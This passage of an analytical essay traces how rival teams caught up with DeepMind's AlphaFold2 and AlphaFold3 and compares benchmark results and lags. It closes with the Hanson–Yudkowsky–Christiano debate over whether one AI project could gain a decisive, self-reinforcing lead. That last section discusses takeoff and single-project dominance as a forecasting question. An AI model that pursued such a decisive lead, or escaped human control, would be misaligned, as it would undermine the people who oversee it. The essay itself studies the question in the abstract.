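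Training Boltz-1 took about a quarter of the computing used to train AlphaFold3. DeepMind trained for nearly 150,000 steps with 256 examples in each, while Boltz-1 used 128 per step. The team attributes some of the reduction to its own changes, such as reordering the operations that process the alignment so that each update could reach the pair table sooner. It tested such changes on smaller networks because it did not have the resources for repeated full-size runs.

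In the May 2025 version of their paper, Wohlwend and colleagues compared the three models on 541 recent structures and 66 targets from CASP15. AlphaFold3 had a slight lead in average all-atom lDDT, which they attributed to its results on DNA and RNA, for which DeepMind had used extra predicted structures in training. The differences on protein pairs and ligands were within the margin of error. They did not separately report results for antibody complexes, where later tests found the largest gap.

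Many of the predictions were physically impossible, with overlapping atoms or strained bonds. Only 43% of Boltz-1's top predictions passed all the checks, compared with 58% of AlphaFold3's and 27% of Chai-1's. The team's remedy was to steer the diffusion process towards structures without such faults:

steered probability of x ∝ p(x) × exp(−λE(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives to structure x, E(x) is a penalty for physical faults, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. For two atoms in separate, unbonded chains, the penalty is:

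max(0.725 × (rᵢ + rⱼ) − dᵢⱼ, 0)

The atoms' radii are rᵢ and rⱼ, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Two carbon atoms with radii of 1.7 Å should be at least 2.47 Å apart. At 2 Å the penalty is 0.47, and at 3 Å it is zero.

Boltz-1 removes noise from several candidate structures at once. At each step it nudges them towards a lower penalty, and every third step it replaces bad candidates with copies of better ones. With this steering, 97% of predictions passed the checks, and accuracy stayed about the same. An outside team had improved on AlphaFold3 in one respect within a year of its publication.

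### OpenFold3

The OpenFold team took longer and aimed for a closer copy of AlphaFold3. It released a first preview of OpenFold3 on 28 October 2025, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. AlQuraishi's laboratory led the work with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Steinegger's group, so the developers of OpenFold and ColabFold were now working on the same model.

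The OpenFold Consortium's *OpenFold3-preview* reports that the first preview of OpenFold3 matched AlphaFold3 on single RNA molecules, but it still lists full parity as a goal. Neurosnap's *OpenFold3*, a summary of the OpenFold team's results, reports that AlphaFold3 was slightly better on single proteins and had its largest lead on antibodies.

The second preview, released in March 2026, came with the training data. OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* reports 13 million artificial protein examples, about 48 times as many as the first OpenFold had used. The team took the sequences from MGnify and predicted each structure with and without templates, using OpenFold's code and DeepMind's AlphaFold2 weights, then kept the prediction with the higher confidence. It also added about 125,000 RNA structures that the first preview had predicted. Training took 155,000 steps on 256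 H100 GPUs.

The team also corrected several errors in the first preview. The code that reads templates, for example, multiplied the numbers of two chains instead of checking whether they were equal.

These are the team's own results for the second preview:

| Task | Benchmark | Compared with AlphaFold3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | FoldBench | level or ahead |
| Protein pairs | FoldBench | slightly behind |
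| Single DNA and RNA molecules | FoldBench | slightly behind |
| Proteins with RNA | FoldBench | level or ahead |
| Proteins with DNA | FoldBench | slightly behind |
| Proteins with ligands | Runs N' Poses | behind |
| Antibodies with their targets | DeepMind's test set | behind |

Most of the FoldBench differences were within statistical variation. On ligands, the gap was smaller when the OpenFold3 team scored each model's best prediction than when it scored the one the model ranked highest. The network could often produce a good structure but failed to rank it first. The team concluded that no reproduction had fully matched AlphaFold3 on every type of molecule.

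### How far to trust the comparisons

Most claims of parity rest on developers' tests of their own models, and many of the differences are small. Hardware alone can produce a difference of several points. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran AlphaFold3 on 60 protein–ligand complexes with the same inputs, weights and settings on several kinds of chip. With five random starts, or seeds, per complex, its success rate varied by up to 6.7 percentage points between chips. That figure is quite uncertain (1.7 to 13.3 points), but a lead of two or three points on a set of this size is very weak evidence that one model is better.

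Matching AlphaFold3 on protein complexes is also less impressive than it sounds, because a rival could do so without matching its new design. CASP16, the 2024 round, was the first to include AlphaFold3. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that it was only slightly better than AlphaFold2-based methods on complexes, and that the difference disappeared when groups ran AlphaFold2 a very large number of times.

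Antibodies and unfamiliar ligands are better tests, because AlphaFold2 gave rivals much less help with them.

### Antibodies

Alignments give poor guidance on antibodies, and AlphaFold3 partly makes up for this by generating many predictions. On DeepMind's test set of 71 antibody complexes, its top-ranked predictions kept improving up to 1,000 seeds, with five structures per seed. Extra seeds helped far less for most other types of molecule.

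The OpenFold3 Team repeated this test. It ran its own model and Protenix-v1 with 1,000 seeds, Boltz-1 with 600 and Chai-1 with 300, stopping early where a model seemed unlikely to catch up. An academic collaborator supplied the AlphaFold3 predictions. OpenFold3 and Protenix-v1 had closed much of the gap, but AlphaFold3 still gained more from extra seeds.

In independent tests, the early reproductions were less accurate than AlphaFold3. On FoldBench, AlphaFold3 predicted 47.9% of antibody interfaces acceptably and 13.4% to a high standard, well ahead of the other models compared, according to the review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches for modeling antibody and TCR* ran AlphaFold3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 with 20 seeds each. AlphaFold3 generally did best on both antibodies and T-cell receptors, which immune cells use to recognise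 fragments of proteins. Boltz-2, which succeeded Boltz-1 in June 2025, was still slightly less accurate overall than AlphaFold3, according to *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*.

AlphaFold3 lost this lead in 2026. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* compares its published scores with those of newer open models, including OpenDDE, which the reference list of *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) credits to Aureka Research. These are the shares of antibody interfaces that each model predicted acceptably:

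| Model | FoldBench | Stricter test set |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 (published scores) | 47.9% | 60.9% |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% | 58.2% |
| OpenDDE | 76.1% | 64.5% |
| OpenDDE, antibody version | – | 68.2% |

ESMFold2 also came out ahead of AlphaFold3 on both sets.

The FoldBench gaps are too large to be chance, since the standard error on 172 interfaces is only about 4 points. But Tamarind Bio ran only the new models itself, on identical inputs and settings, and took AlphaFold3's scores from earlier publications, so different settings may explain part of the gap. AlphaFold3 might also score higher with more attempts. The leads are much smaller on the second set, which is designed to keep recent structures in the training data from inflating the scores, and Protenix-v2 is behind. Tamarind Bio also sells access to the new models, although it says it was sceptical of their developers' claims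 before testing them.

The best open models have probably passed AlphaFold3 on antibodies, though by a smaller margin than the FoldBench scores suggest. This happened about two years after DeepMind's paper at the earliest.

### Ligands unlike the training data

A model can place a ligand correctly because its training data included a similar protein with a similar molecule. Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that Peter Škrinjar and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests for this by sorting protein–ligand complexes by their similarity to the training data. When the OpenFold3 team used the benchmark, AlphaFold3 was the best model overall, but it too did worse on less familiar complexes. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* describes another experiment, in which researchers changed the amino acids in a protein's binding site. AlphaFold3 still tended to place the ligand there, so it seems to have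 relied partly on memorization.

OpenBind, a British project that collects new protein–ligand structures, released OpenBind-0 in August 2026. The model is a version of OpenFold3 trained on PDB structures up to June 2025 and optimised for ligands. Colbert wrote in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (2026) that its developers found it comparable to AlphaFold3 on recent complexes. Steering like Boltz-1's raised the share of predictions that were both accurate and physically possible from 48% to 61%.

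Results on individual drug targets varied far more. For an enterovirus protease, at least one of OpenBind-0's 25 predictions was correct for 92.2% of ligands. For FatA, a plant enzyme, OpenBind-0 reached only 28.2%, about twice the figure for OpenFold3's second preview but below Protenix-v1's 39.4%. For the enzymes that copy the genomes of the dengue and Zika viruses, the models tested stayed below 10%. They often put the ligand in the wrong pocket or got the pocket's shape wrong. Such failures can be missed in an average over many familiar proteins, which matters because drug companies often work on unfamiliar targets.

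More data might help. Robin Röhm, chief executive of the software company Apheris, told Science News that only about 2% of the public structures show a protein with a drug-like molecule. Five drug companies are training OpenFold3 on their private structures through Apheris. Each trains a copy on 4,000 to 8,000 complexes, and Apheris combines the copies into one model without seeing the structures.

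### Isomorphic Labs' private model

While outsiders were catching up with AlphaFold3, Isomorphic Labs developed a better model, IsoDDE, and kept it private. Isomorphic Labs (2026) presented this drug design engine on 10 February. The company reports that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold3 on the Runs N' Poses complexes least like the training data. On a difficult set of antibody complexes, IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2.

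IsoDDE also estimates how strongly a drug binds. The company reports that it does this more accurately than physics-based simulations, which need an experimental structure to start from. It can also find places on a protein where a drug might bind without information about the drug. When the company gave it only the sequence of cereblon, a protein that several cancer drugs act on, it found both the well-known binding site and a hidden one that other researchers had recently discovered by experiment.

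Isomorphic published these results in a 27-page technical report with very little about the method. In Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance, on the scale of an "AlphaFold4", but added that "we know nothing of the details". Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, described the models as "profoundly different" from other efforts, and the company has no plans to explain how they differ.

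Outsiders disagree about whether private data explain the gains. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda, pointed out that the company had tried hard to get access to drug companies' structures. Gabriele Corso, a developer of Boltz, doubted that such data were essential, because his own team was still making progress with public data.

It is hard to tell whether an open model has matched IsoDDE, because outsiders can't run IsoDDE. Open models still appear to be well behind on ligands. In August 2026 OpenBind's developers described their new model as comparable to AlphaFold3, but six months earlier Isomorphic had reported that IsoDDE was twice as accurate as AlphaFold3 on the hardest cases. The gap may be smaller on antibodies. OpenDDE's FoldBench score is 1.6 times AlphaFold3's, and Isomorphic reported a factor of 2.3 for IsoDDE. However, OpenDDE's score counts all acceptable predictions,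 while Isomorphic's figure counts only high-quality ones on a different set of complexes.

### Whether withholding the code slowed rivals

Rivals claimed to match AlphaFold3 sooner than they had claimed to match AlphaFold2. Baidu claimed comparable accuracy less than four months after the AlphaFold3 paper, and the Boltz team did so after six months. The first such claim for AlphaFold2 came eight months after its paper. A blind test of Huawei's model soon supported that claim, but later comparisons showed that the early AlphaFold3 reproductions were clearly less accurate than AlphaFold3 on antibodies.

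The OpenFold team released a model about as accurate as AlphaFold2 within 11 months of DeepMind's paper. For AlphaFold3, it needed nearly 18 months to release a first preview, and after 22 months it still reported gaps. But AlphaFold3 is harder to reproduce because it covers many more kinds of molecule and needs a much larger training set, so the extra time doesn't show how much the withheld code slowed the team.

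The missing code probably delayed rivals by some months. The letter's signatories had expected this, and HelixFold3's date fits their estimate. The missing code can't explain why the reproductions trailed AlphaFold3 on antibodies until 2026, because academics could get DeepMind's inference code and weights from November 2024. The error in OpenFold3's template code was also still in a preview that came out almost a year after that release.

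Training details are a more likely reason for the long delay. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that some of the settings and tricks behind AlphaFold3 appear in neither the code nor the supplement. Abramson and colleagues also found that some of the model's abilities peaked early and then declined while others were still improving, so they had to adjust how often they trained it on each kind of example. DeepMind had withheld AlphaFold2's training code too, but in that case rivals could train on the finished model's predictions. The AlphaFold3 reproductions took their artificial protein examples largely from AlphaFold2, whose predictions contain a lot of information about single proteins but none about ligands.

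AlphaFold2's open release helped rivals reproduce AlphaFold3 sooner. They had a detailed description of AlphaFold3, experienced staff, OpenFold's code and data, ColabFold's search and AlphaFold2's weights. They can use all of these to try to match IsoDDE, but they have no description of its method.

Companies could use AlphaFold2's weights about six months after its paper was published. They still can't use AlphaFold3's weights, but Boltz-1 gave them a similar model about six months after the AlphaFold3 paper.

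## How long each group took and what it needed from DeepMind

How long it took to catch up with AlphaFold2 depends on what counts as catching up. Free access to DeepMind's own model came a month after its paper. An independent but weaker network took about seven months from CASP14, and matching AlphaFold2's accuracy took more than fifteen. Nearly all of these groups used DeepMind's paper, code or predictions, so we can infer little from these dates about how they would have done without that help.

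### Lags and remaining gaps

In the table below, "DeepMind's paper" means the AlphaFold2 paper of July 2021 for the first nine systems and the AlphaFold3 paper of May 2024 for the rest. The gaps come from different tests and scores, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | First public | Months from CASP14 | Months from DeepMind's paper | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | June 2021 | 6.5 | 1 before | 0.13 in TM-score |
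| ColabFold | August 2021 | 8.5 | 1 | none overall |
| Uni-Fold, first version | December 2021 | 12 | 5 | about 3 points of lDDT-Cα |
| Huawei's model | March 2022 | 15.5 | 8 | at most 0.01 in TM-score |
| OpenFold | June 2022 | 19 | 11 | 0.002 in lDDT-Cα |
| HelixFold | July 2022 | 20 | 12 | about 0.01 or less |
| ESMFold | July 2022 | 20 | 12 | 0.05 in TM-score on CAMEO, 0.17 on CASP14 |
| OmegaFold | July 2022 | 20 | 12 | 0.03 in median TM-score |
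| RoseTTAFold2 | May 2023 | 30 | 22 | none, in its developers' tests |
| HelixFold3 | August 2024 | – | 4 | small, in its developers' tests |
| Chai-1 | September 2024 (preprint in October) | – | 4 | behind on antibodies |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | – | 6 | behind on antibodies |
| Protenix | January 2025 | – | 8 | behind on antibodies |
| RosettaFold-3 | August 2025 | – | 15 | narrowed, not closed |
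| OpenFold3, second preview | March 2026 | – | 22 | behind on ligands and antibodies |
| ESMFold2 | May 2026 | – | 25 | ahead on protein pairs and antibodies |

RoseTTAFold is the only system in the table that came out before the AlphaFold2 paper. Its TM-score was 0.13 lower than AlphaFold2's, so a university laboratory had not overtaken DeepMind in about seven months. Some press accounts overstated its performance. Kim, in *Exclusive Interview*, reported that it had instantly surpassed AlphaFold2.

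The groups that retrained AlphaFold2 matched it 8 to 12 months after DeepMind published the paper in July 2021. They could not start in earnest before then. Huawei was the first to report parity, 15.5 months after CASP14, and 7.5 of those months were spent waiting for DeepMind to publish.

Matching AlphaFold2 with a different design took the longest. RoseTTAFold2 came out 30 months after CASP14, though this may overstate the lag by about half a year, because Baek showed benchmark results for it at the CASP15 conference in December 2022. Her slides listed the paper as "in preparation".

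A long lag can also just mean a late start. In August 2026, 27 months after the AlphaFold3 paper, a team led by the South Korean university KAIST presented K-Fold, which predicts the structures of proteins together with drugs, DNA and RNA. The Korea Times' *KAIST unveils homegrown AI model for predicting protein structures, drug binding* (2026) describes K-Fold as part of a government project and reports that the university's president linked it to "sovereign AI". A country that wants its own model may start long after others have shown how to build one, so the shortest lags are better evidence of how hard replication was than the average lag.

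### What each group took

Each group trained a network on the PDB and public sequence databases, or used a network that had been trained on them. The next table shows what else each group needed. "Indirectly" means that the group trained its network on structures predicted with DeepMind's weights.

| System | Knew it was possible | Outline of the method | Full method | Weights | Predicted structures | Main resources from elsewhere |
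|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | yes | yes | no | no | no | second-placed laboratory at CASP14, Microsoft's computing |
| ColabFold | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | MMseqs2, Google's free GPUs |
| OpenFold | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | donated computing, industry partners |
| Huawei's model | yes | yes | yes | indirectly | yes | Huawei's chips and software, university partners |
| ESMFold | yes | yes | in part | indirectly | yes | Meta's language model and computing, OpenFold's code |
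| OmegaFold | yes | yes | in part | no | no | its own language model |
| RoseTTAFold2 | yes | yes | in part | indirectly | yes | the first RoseTTAFold |
| Boltz-1 | yes | yes | yes, as pseudocode | AlphaFold2's, indirectly | AlphaFold2's | OpenFold's data, ColabFold's search |
| OpenFold3 | yes | yes | yes | AlphaFold2's | AlphaFold2's | OpenFold's code, 256 GPUs |
| ESMFold2 | yes | yes | in part | indirectly | yes | its own language model |

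Uni-Fold and HelixFold also followed the full published method. That leaves RoseTTAFold as the only system built without it.

AlphaFold2's predicted structures seem to have mattered less than the method. *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*, a review, names training on those predictions as one of two main reasons why ESMFold did better than earlier single-sequence predictors. But when ESMFold's developers trained a smaller version without them, its lDDT fell by at most 0.04. OmegaFold trained on experimental structures from the PDB, according to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, and its median TM-score was only 0.02 below ESMFold's.

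DeepMind depended on outside work too. In *Deep learning and protein structure modeling*, Baek and Baker (2022) attribute the success of both AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold to the tens of thousands of structures that biologists had solved over 50 years. No company could have bought that data or produced it in a few years. Everyone had equal access to it, which is a large part of why rivals could follow so quickly. Baek and Baker point out that data on proteins bound to small molecules is much scarcer and often private. AlphaFold3 later proved hardest to match on these proteins.

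The groups also had people who already knew the problem well. Baek had been at the Baker laboratory since May 2019, a year and a half before the CASP14 conference. Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose laboratory led OpenFold, had built RGN, by his account the first network trained end to end to predict protein structures. Steinegger had co-written the search program that made ColabFold fast.

Money was less of a constraint for the Baker laboratory than for most academic groups. Besides Microsoft, Baek and colleagues thank the Open Philanthropy Project, Schmidt Futures, the Washington Research Foundation and several public agencies. The paper credits only six people with developing the network.

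### If DeepMind had published nothing after CASP14

This was a realistic prospect in December 2020. The paper on the first AlphaFold had come out more than a year after CASP13, but DeepMind had given two talks at that conference with enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away. DeepMind disclosed less at CASP14. AlQuraishi complained in a blog post, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), that the presentation "barely resembled a methods talk".

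RoseTTAFold, as it stood in June 2021, is the best evidence of what outsiders could do with little information from DeepMind. Physics Today described its developers as having only a rough idea of AlphaFold2's architecture, but that idea was still essential to them. GeekWire reported that Baker told *Science*, "Our work is really based on their advances."

With those hints, one laboratory closed part of the gap in under seven months. Baek and colleagues were still trying to feed predictions back into the network and to use more of each alignment, so the remaining gap of 0.13 would probably have shrunk even without DeepMind's paper.

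Whether the gap would have closed is much less clear. The team was close to recycling, and it could have tried self-distillation once its model was good enough. Triangle updates would have been harder to guess. In a second post, *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi recalls that many people, including his own group, had been trying to force predicted distances to obey the triangle inequality mathematically. They had seen the right problem, but their approach was less effective than DeepMind's triangle updates, which let the network learn the constraint.

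The hints were also a poor guide to which parts mattered. DeepMind had presented its equivariant network as a main feature, and most groups were experimenting with a more complicated kind than DeepMind used, according to Blopig. DeepMind's tests later showed that AlphaFold2 lost little accuracy without its equivariant attention, as long as it kept recycling. Equivariance may well have helped RoseTTAFold, which had no recycling. But a group that started from the list of five advances could easily have spent months on a part that AlphaFold2 barely needed.

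### Why RoseTTAFold can't settle the question

The test ended on 15 July 2021, seven and a half months after it began, when DeepMind published its paper and code. Hardly anyone then had a reason to keep guessing how AlphaFold2 worked. The most successful methods at CASP15 in 2022 incorporated AlphaFold, according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*. "Everyone is using AlphaFold," said Yang Zhang, whose group had long competed with Baker's for the top places. Baker's laboratory also used AlphaFold when it built RoseTTAFold2.

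RoseTTAFold's success does not appear to have caused this early end. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the AlphaFold2 paper, writes that well before the RoseTTAFold preprint, DeepMind already planned to open its code. Blopig first suggested that RoseTTAFold might have put pressure on DeepMind, but corrected this after a source confirmed that the 11 May manuscript already promised the code.

The Baker laboratory also had the best method after AlphaFold2 at CASP14, so most academic groups would have needed longer. Carlos Outeiral, who wrote the Blopig post, knew of two other attempts to reproduce AlphaFold2 from what DeepMind had disclosed. One involved people from EleutherAI, an open research collective. Georgy Derevyanko led the other, which was separate from AlQuraishi's OpenFold. Derevyanko had worked out the main elements of the architecture right after CASP14, but building a working system evidently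 took much more work, because RoseTTAFold was still the best predictor that outsiders could run before DeepMind's release.

A large company might have been faster than the Baker laboratory. By February 2021, Facebook's researchers had independently developed the MSA Transformer, which resembles one part of AlphaFold2. They had far more computing power than the Baker laboratory, which trained its final network on eight GPUs. But DeepMind published its method before any such company had shown whether it could match AlphaFold2 on its own.

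AlphaFold3 is a poor substitute for the missing test, because groups trying to match it had a detailed paper and everything DeepMind had released with AlphaFold2. IsoDDE, Isomorphic Labs' private model, is a better substitute, because outsiders know even less about its method than they learned about AlphaFold2's at CASP14. But they can't run IsoDDE to check whether an open model has matched it.

### How long participants thought it would take

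AlQuraishi gave the most specific estimate. Soon after CASP14, he told a friend that academic researchers would have needed ten years to achieve what DeepMind had. The friend guessed two years. AlQuraishi then wondered whether ten had been too harsh, but after reading the paper he settled on "at least 5-6 years". He thought the paper contained the equivalent of six or seven solid machine learning papers.

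Five to six years after CASP14 would have been late 2025 to late 2026. This roughly agrees with AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast, made before anyone had seen AlphaFold2. He expected a median GDT_TS of 70 to 90 by 2022, and scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. In 2020, the runner-up to AlphaFold2 performed about as well as he had expected the field to perform by then.

He also warns against using the jump from trRosetta to RoseTTAFold to measure how fast academic research was moving, since that jump drew on DeepMind's ideas. He suggests comparing the Baker laboratory's entries at CASP13 and CASP14 instead, though that improvement also owed a lot to the first AlphaFold.

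AlQuraishi's estimate is for academic researchers who would have had to find the whole approach themselves. It is probably too long if DeepMind had given its talk and then released nothing more. He argued in December 2020 that knowing a solution exists matters a great deal. Before CASP14, nobody could tell whether the problem would take a year, a decade or a century. Afterward, he regarded most of the remaining problems, such as predicting complexes, as engineering. The same reasoning applies to reproducing AlphaFold2.

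Outeiral was disappointed to find no surprises in the paper, because its ideas matched what DeepMind had presented at CASP14. He credited the result to superb engineering and access to computing, and thought an academic group with similar ideas could not have made them work. AlQuraishi saw many new ideas in the paper and was struck by how little DeepMind had relied on brute force. But he too thought the software engineering would be the hardest part for academia to replicate, harder than getting enough computing power.

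The Baker laboratory's experience partly supports both of them, because the team had the general idea but still had to try many ways of passing information between the parts of its network. The retrainings fit their shared point about engineering, since three of the first four came from companies and the fourth, OpenFold, had companies as founding members.

AlQuraishi thought organisation mattered as well. DeepMind's CASP14 abstract listed 18 joint first authors, all working on the same problem, whereas students and postdocs in a university laboratory come and go and have to build their own careers.

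Baek and Baker were well placed to make their own estimate, but their 2022 commentary does not include one. They say that forecasts of progress in their field had been much less accurate than the models' predictions. Jumper does not seem to have given a public estimate either.

If DeepMind had given its talk but published no paper, two to four years after CASP14 seems a reasonable guess for when other groups would have fully matched AlphaFold2. The lower end would have been more likely if a large company had joined the effort. Six years seems too long given RoseTTAFold's rapid start. Much less than two years would have been surprising, because the Baker laboratory took 30 months to reach parity even with DeepMind's paper and predictions.

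## What the catch-up suggests about leads from a single AI breakthrough

AI forecasters have argued since 2008 about whether one insight could put a project so far ahead that nobody else would catch up. Such a project might largely decide by itself how the world uses very capable AI. AlphaFold2 comes up in this argument. DeepMind's lead was large and sudden, and outsiders could measure it, so we can check some of the forecasters' claims against what rivals later achieved.

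### One project or the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began the argument in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide to the exchange, they debated again in person in June 2011. Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", in a passage that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and by "local" he meant within one system, while the rest of the world changed little. He thought an AI that could improve its own design would become far more intelligent than anything else, and could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

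Hanson doubted that such an advance would stay local. In the opening posts of his debate with Yudkowsky, he asked readers whether they would invest in UberTool, an imaginary company that had found a set of tools that improve one another and kept them to itself in order to outgrow everyone else. He then compared UberTool with Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which developed the mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, partly to speed up its own work. Engelbart's ideas changed computing, but other organisations adopted them, and his laboratory never dominated the industry.

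Hanson expected AI to develop in much the same way, with many projects buying, copying and building on each other's improvements. According to *Tracing the steps*, a blog post about the 2011 debate, he asked whether a small nucleus would end up controlling all resources or the whole civilisation would take part.

AlphaFold2 supports Yudkowsky's view that a single AI project can jump far ahead of the others, but it also supports Hanson's view that such a lead does not last long.

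### What Yudkowsky and Christiano said about AlphaFold2

By 2021 the main defender of the gradual view was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says he took over the role from Hanson, whose scenario started from uploaded human brains and had come to look less likely. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities. The two then argued about it in a chat and published the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

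Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one. That AI would already be very valuable, so many companies would be investing heavily, and it would be hard for any of them to get far ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that a precursor with most of the technology may have almost none of the effect. The first AlphaFold was a precursor, but only AlphaFold2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining structures. He listed AlphaFold2 alongside fission weapons and the Wright brothers' aeroplane as cases of a "secret sauce". He wrote that its pieces had precedents scattered around the AI field, but "Deepmind alone actually knows how to combine that stuff" without an earlier example to follow. He also thought events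 had refuted Hanson's expectation that somebody else would have a system 90% as good before DeepMind built AlphaFold2.

Christiano did not think they could learn much from AlphaFold2. He said he had no idea what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was small. His view allows for big jumps where few people have spent much money. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, showed what happens when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers. He would be surprised if a project produced results worth far more than it cost in an area where many others were already spending heavily.

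### How well those remarks hold up

Yudkowsky was right that nobody else had anything close to AlphaFold2 at CASP14. The Baker laboratory's entry, which finished second, was less accurate than RoseTTAFold, which came six and a half months later and used hints from DeepMind's talk. RoseTTAFold reached 85% of AlphaFold2's mean TM-score on the CASP14 domains. Whether a system is "90% as good" depends heavily on the score used, but the runner-up would fall short on any common measure.

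Christiano's explanation partly fits the CASP14 result. About 100 teams took part, but most were university groups, and few could have put as many people on one system as DeepMind, which listed 18 joint first authors. However, large companies had two years to respond after DeepMind won in 2018, with a result that *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* describes as within the usual expectations of academic progress, if at an accelerated rate. In 2020 DeepMind won by far more. Evidently, competitors do not always appear in time, even after a public demonstration. Christiano could answer that there was too little money in protein structures to attract them, which would make AlphaFold2 a weak test of his view.

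DeepMind's lead did not last long after the 2021 conversation. Huawei reported parity on 14 March 2022, exactly six months later, and three more teams had followed by July. Yudkowsky had credited DeepMind with being able to build such a system "without a prior example". None of the four teams had shown that it could do this, but once DeepMind published AlphaFold2, they had an example to work from.

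AlphaFold2 also doesn't fit the idea of a "single insight" well. DeepMind's own tests showed that its accuracy depended on many mechanisms, several of which built on public ideas such as attention. That fits Hanson's view of a shared stock of techniques, but for more than a year only DeepMind had put the mechanisms together, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

### Why a lead might be short

The case for short leads is that ideas spread through talks, papers and departing staff, and that other groups learn from a public success that the problem is solvable and roughly where to look for a solution. The history of AlphaFold2 is a better test of some of these claims than of others.

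Researchers picked up ideas from talks, but slowly and with errors. The Baker laboratory took five features from DeepMind's presentation and still had to build and compare many networks to learn how to connect the features. Other groups worked on elaborate equivariant networks, which turned out to matter little for AlphaFold2's accuracy.

DeepMind's paper helped other groups far more than its earlier talk did. Eight months after the paper was published, a rival reported matching AlphaFold2. The Baker laboratory had worked from the talk for almost as long, and its model was still 0.13 behind AlphaFold2 in TM-score.

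There is hardly any evidence about how staff moves affect a lead. None of the main rivals seems to have got the method by hiring from DeepMind, and after July 2021 they had no need to. The best-documented move was by the ESMFold team, which left Meta and built ESMFold2 elsewhere, so the knowledge was not tied to Meta. But the team was continuing its own work, so its move does not show that a rival can learn a secret method by hiring one or two people.

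Every group knew that the problem could be solved, so it is difficult to say how much that knowledge helped. CASP14 did change some people's plans. The Baker laboratory moved on from trRosetta, and at least two other groups started trying to reproduce AlphaFold2. The ESMFold team, however, continued the work on language models that it had begun before CASP14.

### Why DeepMind's lead may have been unusually easy to close

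DeepMind chose to publish how AlphaFold2 worked. A company that wanted to stay ahead would have kept the method secret, and probably the model too. Rivals might then have needed two to four years to match AlphaFold2, as argued in the previous section. Isomorphic Labs has since kept its own model private, and nobody outside the company can say with confidence how far ahead it is.

Any group could also download the Protein Data Bank and the sequence databases, and training took little computation by the standards of today's leading models. AlphaFold2's two training runs took at most about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, which is about 4,400 times as much. Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, no university laboratory could repeat GPT-5's training with donated computing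 time.

DeepMind kept developing new models while others caught up. Other groups quickly reproduced the first AlphaFold after the 2018 competition, but DeepMind was ahead again two years later. By the time rivals had matched AlphaFold2 on single proteins, DeepMind had published AlphaFold-Multimer. AlphaFold3 followed in 2024 and Isomorphic's model in 2026.

DeepMind alone led the field for the fifteen and a half months after CASP14. Since May 2024, it or Isomorphic has had the most accurate known model for at least some important tasks, such as predicting how unfamiliar drugs bind to proteins. These two periods cover nearly four of the six years since CASP14. Each lead was temporary, but a rival who spends a year copying the current model can finish just as the next one appears.

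This makes short lags less reassuring. In Hanson's account, Engelbart lost his lead because others developed his ideas further. DeepMind, however, had the money and staff to keep developing its own ideas.

### When a few months could be enough

A short lead may matter much more for AI systems that can do AI research than for protein structure predictors, which can't, because the leader can use its model to build the next one.

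Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to speed up AI research at some point, but disagreed about how suddenly. Christiano gave an example in which each successive doubling of AI's abilities takes 12 months, then six, then three. Suppose that a rival follows the same path as the leader, always eight months behind, which is how long it took Huawei to match AlphaFold2 after DeepMind's paper. While the doubling time stays constant, the leader's advantage is:

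advantage = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If a rival is eight months behind and capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is 1.6 times as capable. The ratio rises to 2.5 if capability doubles every six months, 6.3 if every three months, and 256 if every month. Faster doubling therefore widens the capability gap even when the rival stays eight months behind.

Yudkowsky thinks the change could be more abrupt than any sequence of doublings, and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, shrinking by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If each releases 1.001, the reaction grows by about the same factor. Comparing the two reactors beforehand would have shown a difference of 0.2%. He argues that an AI slightly too weak to sustain its own improvement may similarly look almost as good as one that can.

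Christiano finds this implausible for AI. He expects a system that could take off in a month to appear years before one that could take off in a day. The earlier system would be useful to a whole industry, so rivals would be speeding up too.

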